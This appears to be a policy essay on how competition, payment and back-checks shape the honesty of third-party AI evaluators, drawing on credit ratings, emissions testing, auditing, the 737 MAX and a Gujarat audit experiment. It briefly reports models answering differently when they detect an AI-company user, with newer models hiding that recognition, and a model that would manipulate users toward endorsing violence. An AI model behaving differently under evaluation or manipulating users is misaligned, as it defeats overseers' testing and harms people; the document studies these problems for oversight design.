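The evidence against competition looks stronger for structured products, where issuers can shop for ratings. An agency can't rate these products from public accounts, so an issuer can avoid an unwanted rating by withholding information. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* covers a period when the incumbents' reputations were extremely poor and they had little fee income to gain from inflating ratings. New agencies still gave higher ratings than the incumbents, and the incumbents' ratings rose with shopping. The paper also reports suggestive evidence that the incumbents became more generous as the entrants gained market share.

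Evidence on whether competition inflates government credit ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which uses ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient in order to win business, though regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. So a lenient entrant doesn't always lead incumbents to raise their ratings. Inflation is still a worry in private credit (loans made outside banks and public markets). After the auto lender Tricolor collapsed, Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) reported a broader suspicion, not a measured finding, that ratings in this market may be "systemically inflated".

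### Emissions tests in New York

Car inspections provide a simpler test. In New York State, drivers must have their vehicles' emissions tested at licensed private facilities, most of which are repair shops. Because the state restricts the price, a shop can win customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A loyal customer may then bring in service and repair work for years.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28,001,355 tests from 11,423 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which suggests a reason for their leniency. Price regulation stops rivals from lowering *f* in the honesty condition, so rivals affect a facility mainly by making its customers easier to lose.

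Bennett and colleagues found that competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose test results were easiest to manipulate. Drivers in areas with many repair shops might own cleaner cars, but that alone wouldn't explain this difference. Cars built before 1996 take a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can manipulate by making temporary adjustments or testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's. From 2004, newer cars took a test that is harder to fake because it reads faults recorded by the car's own computer.

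New facilities were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency. They had few regular customers and poor odds of survival, so they had less to lose by cheating and more to gain. Facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before. Competition also reduced the number of strict facilities, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on strict evaluators to expose lenient ones.

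Fraud is common in vehicle testing. Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass. In a 2001 covert audit in Salt Lake City, nearly 10% of facilities openly tested one car in place of another.

Unlike a repair shop, an AI evaluator has few clients, publishes under its own name, and employs people who often care a great deal about safety. A single false pass could ruin its reputation, whereas a repair shop is little known outside its neighbourhood. But among repair shops, additional competitors had the strongest effect where there were few to begin with, and a market for frontier AI evaluation would also start with few.

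### A new rater with stricter standards

New rating agencies don't always inflate ratings to win business. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) describes one that did the opposite. The paper also quotes Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, who told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002 that new agencies had historically attracted issuers by offering higher ratings. Companies that already dominate a market often warn that entrants will lower standards, and McDaniel had an obvious interest in keeping them out.

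For decades a single agency, A.M. Best, dominated the rating of American insurers' ability to pay claims. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. It issued full ratings for only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992, but for more than 250 by the end of the decade.

Doherty and colleagues used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, then compared the ratings that insurers of similar strength received. They found that S&P set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar grade. A second analysis accounted for insurers' choice of whether to get an S&P rating. S&P's standards were still higher, and the insurers that bought its rating were the stronger ones within each A.M. Best grade.

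Because grades are coarse, an insurer near the top of its A.M. Best grade looks no better to customers than one near the bottom. The stronger insurer will pay to take a stricter test because passing it would set it apart. A lenient second rating wouldn't help, since weaker insurers could get one too. Doherty and colleagues also report that A.M. Best responded to S&P's entry by disclosing more information.

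Becker and Milbourn point out that the result relies on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been. Weaker insurers also had no reason to buy the stricter rating, so customers learned more from S&P's entry about strong insurers than about weak ones. Similarly, a safety-minded developer might hire a demanding evaluator to distinguish itself from its competitors, but that wouldn't subject a reckless developer to the same scrutiny.

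Insurers usually added S&P's rating to A.M. Best's rather than replacing it. In 2000 A.M. Best covered 94.7% of insurers and S&P 27.5%, so most companies with an S&P rating must have had both. If an insurer could have dropped one rating and shown only the other, it would have had more reason to look for a lenient entrant.

### Who wants the verdict to be right

Insurers chose and paid S&P, much as drivers choose and pay an inspection facility, so client choice alone can't explain why S&P was strict and the facilities were lenient. The more important difference is probably who uses the result. Companies that buy insurance lose money if their insurer can't pay claims, so they usually require a high rating, and insurance brokers often won't recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−. Buyers and brokers have good reason to learn which agency's ratings are more reliable. A driver only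 needs to pass, and the state, which wants an accurate test, isn't the facility's customer.

Even within insurance, the pressure depends on the buyer. State guarantee funds protect people who insure their cars and homes if an insurer fails, and these customers give ratings less attention. Where customers do consider ratings, a private rater can be tougher than the government. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than official capital standards did and had a lasting effect on how at least some insurers managed the risk.

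Becker and Milbourn draw a related contrast with equity analysts, who recommend shares to investors. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) found that competition had positive effects among these analysts. The institutional investors who use the recommendations pay for them indirectly, while the companies being analyzed don't pay.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI evaluation looks more like car inspection than like the work of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which supporters of private evaluators often cite. Manufacturers pay UL to test electrical and other products. Weil says this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure, so manufacturers need a certificate that customers trust. Much of the harm from frontier AI would instead fall on third parties. For example, a rogue model could attack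 a company that had never used it, without directly harming its developer or its user. Weil therefore expects a developer that shops among evaluators to find a lenient one, and would rather have insurers with their own money at risk do the checking.

This argument is convincing for catastrophic risks, but too pessimistic about some others. A bank that lets AI agents handle payments will lose money if they are unreliable. It could well prefer a developer whose agents have passed a demanding evaluation, and an evaluator might build a business on strictness, as S&P did. But the bank gains little from knowing whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon. So an evaluator can have a deserved reputation for rigour on reliability and still face little commercial pressure to be rigorous about the worst risks.

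The law can give developers a reason to get evaluated without giving them a reason to choose an accurate evaluator. If a pass from any licensed evaluator satisfies a legal requirement or gives protection in court, a developer gets the same benefit from a lenient evaluator as from a strict one. Weil notes that developers would typically choose and pay their evaluators under the current proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

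Legal force also weakens the honesty condition. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, investors punish a dishonest agency by ignoring its ratings, which makes them worthless to issuers. But an AI evaluator whose pass counts in law could lose the public's trust and still keep its clients until the government revoked its licence. Exposure might even bring it new clients who wanted a lenient evaluator.

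### Hidden reports and slow feedback

Issuers of structured products can avoid being rated by Moody's and S&P in a way that corporate borrowers can't. AI developers are closer to the issuers of structured products, because an evaluator can't properly test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. After release, anyone can test the public version and publish the results, much as a rating agency can grade a bond without being hired. This provides some protection against developers shopping for a favorable evaluation of what the model can do, but little when the evaluation depends on internal records or on how the company uses models it hasn't released.

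Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before the agency proposes a rating and that every rating become public, because neither measure is enough alone. In their model, upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, since it earns the same whatever it finds, but the issuer can still withhold a result it dislikes. Compulsory publication prevents this. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main agencies under which issuers would pay upfront. Bolton and colleagues also consider making every issuer buy ratings from both agencies in the model, which would end shopping and make honesty the better choice for each agency.

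Upfront payment gives an agency less reason to spend money on careful analysis, because the agency gets paid regardless of its findings. Bolton and colleagues therefore want someone to enforce minimum standards for the agency's methods. This would be harder in AI evaluation, where experts still disagree about what a good method is.

Publication rules would also fail to reveal some of the shopping for favorable evaluators. An issuer can informally ask a rating agency what rating to expect before commissioning one. An AI developer may be able to do something similar without contacting evaluators, by running their published tests on its own model before deciding which one to hire. Assigning evaluators at random would address this by taking the choice away from the developer. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat assigned pollution auditors this way.

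The chance of discovery, *p*, depends partly on how soon mistakes come to light. Agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before the borrower has to repay, so a lenient rating can look fine for a long time. Equity analysts make short-term predictions that investors can soon check. In car emissions testing, anyone is unlikely ever to trace one vehicle's extra pollution back to the facility that passed it.

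An error in a capability test may become obvious within days of a model's release, once other teams try the same tasks. A mistaken judgement about catastrophic misuse, or about how a model would behave with much more autonomy, might not come to light for years. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times, and the evaluator can say its verdict applied only to the old model. Even a disaster wouldn't necessarily show that the evaluator had been lenient, since an honest assessment can miss things too. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell leniency from honest error after a default, which they admit is somewhat extreme.

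If a dishonest evaluator has a 1% chance of being caught, a $5 million fee exceeds the expected loss unless the evaluator has at least $500 million of future business at stake. Few specialist AI evaluators are likely to have that much to lose. A back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the work, could raise the chance of discovery without waiting for an accident. If the chance rose to 20%, the expected loss would match the fee with only $25 million of future business at stake.

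## How many evaluators the market can support

An evaluator of frontier models has few possible clients, so losing even one hurts its finances. Its salaries and rent don't fall when a client leaves. If four developers each paid it $5 million a year and it spent $18 million, losing one would turn a $2 million surplus into a $3 million deficit until it cut staff. A developer that leaves has to brief a new team and check its security, which probably costs much less than a delayed release.

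Adding evaluators makes this worse unless developers also hire more of them. Suppose that *N* developers each hire *k* evaluators, and that *E* evaluators share the work equally. Each evaluator then has *Nk*/*E* clients, and losing one costs it *E*/(*Nk*) of its income. With six developers, the loss looks like this:

| Evaluators in the market | Income lost with one client, if each developer hires one evaluator | Income lost with one client, if each developer hires two |
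|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% |

Having several evaluators per developer, as the AI Evaluator Forum calls for, would therefore also make each evaluator less dependent on any one developer.

The international code of ethics for accountants requires an audit firm to take precautions when one public interest entity, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of the firm's fees two years in a row, and generally to resign if this lasts five years. An AI evaluator would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%.

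A developer can credibly threaten to switch evaluators only if another capable one has staff to spare. A shortage of evaluators therefore gives an established one some bargaining power, which it would lose as more entered the market. But the shortage protects the evaluator much less if the developer is free to hire nobody.

### Developers, staff and budgets

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition of "frontier". Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR has also worked with Amazon. Adding Microsoft, Thinking Machines Lab and SpaceX's AI division makes eight American companies, though they are not all equally close to the frontier. Chinese developers would add several more, but METR lists none of them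 as partners.

There are more evaluators than this on paper. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counts twelve member organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, with some of the same people recurring on their boards and elsewhere. One member, the Center for Democracy and Technology, mainly works on policy. Probably far fewer evaluators can assess an unreleased model in depth. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire has reportedly been in talks about a sale, which could reduce the number further.

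METR's website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. In October 2026, Anthropic admitted six METR employees to its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If METR sent six technical staff to each of the four companies in its pilot, it would have only one of the 25 left.

Budgets are also small by the standards of the industry. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. The report was an appeal to donors, so METR may have spent more or less. AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, designs standards for AI audits. It told Fortune in January 2026 that it was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years. That comes to about $460,000 per person per year,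 including overheads.

Developers and evaluators rarely publish the price of an assessment, but staff costs give a rough idea. At AVERI's rate, six people working for three months would cost about $700,000, and twelve would cost about $1.4 million. Computing costs for long tests of AI agents could add a lot to that.

These numbers also give a rough limit on the size of the market. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. Six developers would need 18 risk evaluations a year. At $1.4 million each, evaluators would earn about $25 million in total, enough to support one or two organisations on the scale of METR's $15 million request. If every developer had to hire two evaluators each time, the market could support about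 three such organisations. Developers could easily afford to pay more, so the estimate would be much higher if the law required deeper evaluations.

METR takes no fees from developers, so if one stopped working with it, METR would lose access but not income. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Her account is secondhand, but it describes the pressure one would expect with so few companies to study.

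### Why new evaluators struggle to enter

The main shortage is of people. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must match the development team role for role. For example, auditors can't audit how a developer builds its training data if none of them understands that work. Matching every role may be too demanding for a narrow capability test, but it seems about right for judging a company's overall risk.

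Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that the skills evaluators need are split between people who understand how AI systems fail and people who understand auditing, including its rules on evidence and independence. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, a California bill that would have licensed private overseers, and the state's Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom hoped to become one of them.

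Evaluators compete for these people with the companies they assess. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than three times AVERI's planned total spending per person. Some people will accept lower pay for work they believe in. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes and turning contractors into employees. But it's hard to see how a dozen organisations could all recruit this way.

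Evaluators also need computing power, which they often get from developers, as METR does. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free credits from six companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A newcomer without such credits would have to buy access at full price from the companies it hoped to assess. Costs are likely to rise as models take on longer tasks, since testing an agent that can work for days may take days.

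A developer must trust an evaluator with its secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A new evaluator would have to pay for such security before it had any income from clients. Anthropic's approach of giving visiting staff company equipment and workspace lowers the cost, but it also lets Anthropic decide who gets in.

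Methods go out of date quickly too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model may also detect who is testing it. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied what they were told about the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models told that the user worked at an AI company tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones don't.

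Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development. Apollo is now preparing to work inside AI companies, which requires different staff and security from testing a finished model remotely.

Rapid change can help a newcomer, because the established evaluators' old tests lose value as well. Transluce and Goodfire entered the market by developing new tools. But a newcomer with a better method still has to persuade someone to use it. In the wider market for AI assurance, which covers tests of all kinds of AI products, clients can't easily tell who is competent. Fathom says they therefore call "one of the handful of recognized names". Uncertainty about who is liable when an approved system causes harm also deters new firms.

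### Concentration among financial auditors

Financial auditing has been highly concentrated for decades. Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit nearly all large American public companies, so auditing is a natural place to study whether having few overseers lowers quality. Researchers often compare American metropolitan areas, because audit firms work through local offices and some cities have more evenly matched competitors than others.

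In *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) found that in areas with more competition among auditors, companies were more likely to issue restatements, which correct accounts they have already published. Audits are supposed to catch such errors before publication, so regulators worried about concentration would expect the opposite. In later work with Julie Persellin, they found that companies appeared to shop successfully for favourable audit opinions on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud, mainly where competition was strong.

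Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) reached the opposite conclusion in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*. They studied accruals, the accounting estimates that let a company move profit between years. A company about to narrowly miss analysts' profit forecast can use generous estimates to meet it. They found that auditors seemed to tolerate this more in concentrated local markets.

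The studies use different, imperfect signs of bad auditing. Someone has to discover an error before a company restates its accounts, so restatements could be more common in competitive areas partly because new auditors find their predecessors' mistakes. Unusual accruals are a statistical estimate of manipulation, and some will reflect legitimate differences between businesses. Competitive cities may also differ from concentrated ones in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Or both findings could be right, with competition making auditors more willing to give way on some matters and concentration making them complacent about others.

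*Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013), a study of 42 countries, may help explain the disagreement. Clients of the four large audit firms reported higher-quality earnings in countries where those firms together had a bigger share of the market, but lower-quality earnings where one or two of the four dominated the others. This suggests a few evenly matched overseers may be better than many small ones or one dominant one. That is a concern for AI evaluation, where METR has worked with most of the leading American developers and none of its private rivals clearly matches its standing.

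Concentration also makes overseers difficult to punish. In 2005 American prosecutors let KPMG avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Arthur Andersen had collapsed after its conviction three years earlier, and many observers thought the authorities were unwilling to go from four large audit firms to three. A government with only two or three capable AI evaluators would face the same problem if one of them was lenient.

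### Boeing and the single regulator

One way to avoid competition is to give the job to a single public agency. Boeing, for example, couldn't replace the Federal Aviation Administration with a more lenient American regulator. But it still gained a great deal of influence over how the agency certified the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA's programme for delegating certification. Boeing appointed them and paid their salaries, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA delegated the work because it could not have hired enough engineers to inspect every part of every aircraft.

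The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes and published its findings in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

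In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of these authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

The FAA's thin supervision may have been mostly due to a lack of money, and Congress had encouraged the agency to delegate. Its overruling of specialists at Boeing's request looks more like capture. Boeing didn't need to threaten to take its business elsewhere to have influence, because it was the country's only maker of large airliners, it knew more about its designs than the FAA did, and a delay would have let Airbus take some of its sales.

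Other countries' regulators provided some competition, but they did little good until they stopped relying on the FAA's work and checked it themselves. They had largely accepted the American certification before the second crash, on 10 March 2019. China then grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. European officials insisted on their own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the Americans.

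### Choosing between public and private evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to divide the work between public and private bodies. It compares nine American and European oversight schemes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio equipment and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or poorly understood, where checking was expensive, and where auditors needed sensitive information.

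From these cases they derive a three-step logic:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If a mistake could do great harm, the risks are uncertain, and the auditor needs secret information or costly tests, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. A public body may be able to inspect a few nuclear plants closely, but not every new radio device.
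3. Match the work to the type of auditor whose strengths fit it. Public auditors are more independent but slower to adapt, while auditors chosen by the company are flexible but have a reason to be "lenient for re-selection".

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's internal workings. They think private evaluators under public supervision could handle most governance and security audits, as well as standard tests that need only a model's answers. This division makes sense as a guard against capture because it keeps private evaluators away from the work where leniency would be hardest for outsiders to detect.

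Having only a few developers makes it hard to sustain competing private evaluators, but it keeps the number of audits low enough for a public body to do them. Even so, Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff. A thorough assessment of a single threat might take up to a dozen people. Assessing six developers at once would then take up to 72, nearly three times the number of technical staff METR lists.

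The estimate is rough because Stein and colleagues scaled it to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and they admit that an industry's size is a poor guide to how much auditing it needs. Their comparison describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't directly measure whether it works. They place aviation among the schemes with heavy public involvement, but the 737 MAX shows how much of that work a regulator can hand back to the manufacturer. Step two makes this a real danger for AI, because letting the developer collect the evidence will often seem efficient to a public body that lacks staff.

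### A public rival to private evaluators

Government institutes could also recheck private evaluators' work. An institute that doesn't depend on developers' fees has less reason to be lenient than a rival evaluator does.

The institute would need to repeat only some of the assessments. If it chose a quarter of them at random and recognised an undeserved pass 80% of the time, an evaluator that previously faced a 1% chance of discovery would face about 21%. With 18 risk evaluations a year, the institute would repeat four or five. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has reported funding of about £66 million a year, could probably afford that. It would need the same version of the model and the same access as the private evaluator, or the evaluator could blame any disagreement on the difference.

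Getting this access may be the hardest part. The British and American institutes have mostly tested models with developers' cooperation, so a developer could refuse a second test unless the law required it. An institute that fears losing access may then become careful in the same way as the evaluators who spoke to Bauer-Kahan. It also answers to ministers, who may want to attract AI companies or avoid a quarrel with them.

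Some public bodies also have financial ties to the private evaluators. If the AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office checked METR's work, it would be judging an organisation it had chosen to pay. It could have another evaluator check the work, but there are so few that the one it used might be METR's main competitor.

Public and private bodies would also be hiring from the same small group of experts. Irwin reports that many supporters of private oversight think government is too slow and bureaucratic to do this work. But Sara Jacobs, a member of the US House of Representatives, says a bill she is preparing with Don Beyer would have the government do some of the evaluation while the private market grows. If the government kept some of its evaluation staff afterwards, they could check the private evaluators. A proposed annual federal report on the market for independent verification organisations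 would help show whether there were enough private evaluators to take over the rest of the government's evaluation work.

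## Who pays the evaluator

Back-checks catch leniency after it happens, but changing who pays an evaluator could remove some of the reason for it. The money can come from the developer, donors, government, or people who rely on the verdict, such as customers and investors. All of these payers have preferences about what the evaluator does.

A developer that pays for an evaluation wants a favourable verdict quickly. Donors care less whether a particular model passes, so they can fund work that no developer would commission. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, the nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge was describing a grant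 it wanted donors to support, so it had reason to pick a flattering example. Still, Google seems very unlikely to have paid an outsider to publish that result.

Donors probably influence what evaluators study more than what they conclude. Bak-Coleman argues that many evaluators grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that this funding was nominally for existential risks and AI safety. Evaluators with such donors may neglect more ordinary harms. They also have some reason to sound alarmed, since a donor who worries about a danger may lose interest if the evaluator keeps reporting that it is small. Some donors also hold stakes in developers, so even donor funding can tie an evaluator to developers' interests.

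Governments can pay for evaluation out of taxes, so the funding doesn't depend on the developers' goodwill. But a government that wants its own country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome a damning report, and it can cut the evaluator's budget. It may also provide too little money from the start. Founders Pledge recommended $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop evaluations for the EU AI Office on the grounds that the office had a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacked the capacity to do so.

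People who rely on a verdict have the best reason to want it accurate. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the early 1970s, when they began charging issuers instead. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one charging issuers and the other charging investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency that charged issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

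A rating agency that charges investors struggles to cover its costs, because ratings are hard to keep secret and people who don't pay can use them too. An AI evaluator could reserve its reports for subscribers, but then the public wouldn't see them. Subscribers would also pay little to learn about dangers that fall on other people.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a different way of paying auditors. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. In the group they studied, each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. The rules looked strict, because an audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off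 auditors who filed false reports.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Duflo and colleagues inferred from this gap that auditors often didn't take all the measurements. Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants had all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

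The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the result.
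3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. About 44% of those back-check readings were above the legal limit, but only about 16% of the auditors' own readings were. Auditors had falsely reported roughly 29% of readings as legal. They tended to report figures just under the limit, as these results for suspended particles in the air show:

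| Plants | Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Back-check readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was legal when the plant was in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from more honest auditors signing up.

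Plants in the new system also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

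The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties on plants slightly above the limit, but it did in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, on assumptions they describe as strong.

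### Which change did the work

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

The earlier condition for profitable leniency, *f* > *pV*, illustrates the difficulty because the package may have changed every term. With a flat fee from the pool, an auditor no longer earned more for a favourable report unless the plant paid a bribe, so *f* fell. Back-checks raised *p*, the chance of discovery. The work also paid nearly twice the usual price, which may have raised *V*, the value of the future business an auditor could lose. But Duflo and colleagues estimate that the extra cost of honest audits was about as large as the extra pay, so *V* may not have risen much.

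They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If a central pool pays but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can attract plants by being lenient. If auditors get higher pay without checks, they can keep the money or pass some back to the plant. And random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

When the researchers introduced the bonuses at the start of the second year, auditors in the new system suddenly reported pollution about 0.26 standard deviations higher relative to the comparison group. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, and they also showed auditors their first-year scores at the same time. Learning that their work had been scored might have improved the reports even without the money.

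The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a plant back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check those too. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative. A government that adopted a central pool without back-checks would be trying something the experiment didn't test.

### Why AI is harder to audit this way

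Gujarat had plenty of auditors to choose from, with 42 firms auditing plants in the study in the first year. Random assignment removes the developer's choice of evaluator, but if only three evaluators can assess a frontier model in depth, the result isn't very hard to guess. A developer that doesn't know which one it will get can try to stay on good terms with all three, for example by offering them free computing.

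Frequent reassignment would also waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. The same probably applies to AI evaluators who work inside a developer, but a longer assignment also gives the developer more time to win them over.

The bigger difference is that AI evaluators have no agreed scale for the risk of losing control of a model. Pollution auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures, so the researchers could base the bonus on how far apart their readings were. Under the Gujarat formula, an AI evaluator who discovered a dangerous ability that the back-checker missed would count as inaccurate and earn less. That would encourage evaluators to run the tests they expect the back-checker to run and leave out unusual ones.

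Capability tests suit the Gujarat approach better, and in one respect they are easier to check than pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker may get different readings. A developer can save an exact copy of a model and give it to both the auditor and the back-checker, though their results may still differ if one is better at getting the model to perform.

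The plants also faced a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that submitted audits. If a government has no comparable power over developers, paying evaluators differently might produce more honest reports without making the models safer. The effect might also fade. Duflo and colleagues followed the plants for only two years, and they warn that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

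### What AI evaluators accept from developers

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising post that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and gifts they direct others to make. It relies on foundations, pooled charitable funds, other individuals, and public money from Britain and the EU.

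Free computing power is the main exception. Several developers have continued to provide it for METR's research when METR wasn't evaluating any of their systems. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. A developer that dislikes a report could withdraw the computing power, although METR could replace at least some of it if its donors paid.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, is more permissive about money and more specific about disclosure. Transluce may accept payment from developers, including for evaluations, but must disclose when an evaluation was paid for. It hasn't done any paid evaluations so far. It also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. In 2025 the developers gave nothing, but Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted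 donations.

The Anthropic employees' share is more than twice the 15% threshold that accountants use for fees from a single client, though donations aren't fees, and a group of employees isn't the same as their employer. An employee may well donate because they want stricter scrutiny of the company. But readers can only judge how much the donations matter if they know the figure, and few evaluators publish one.

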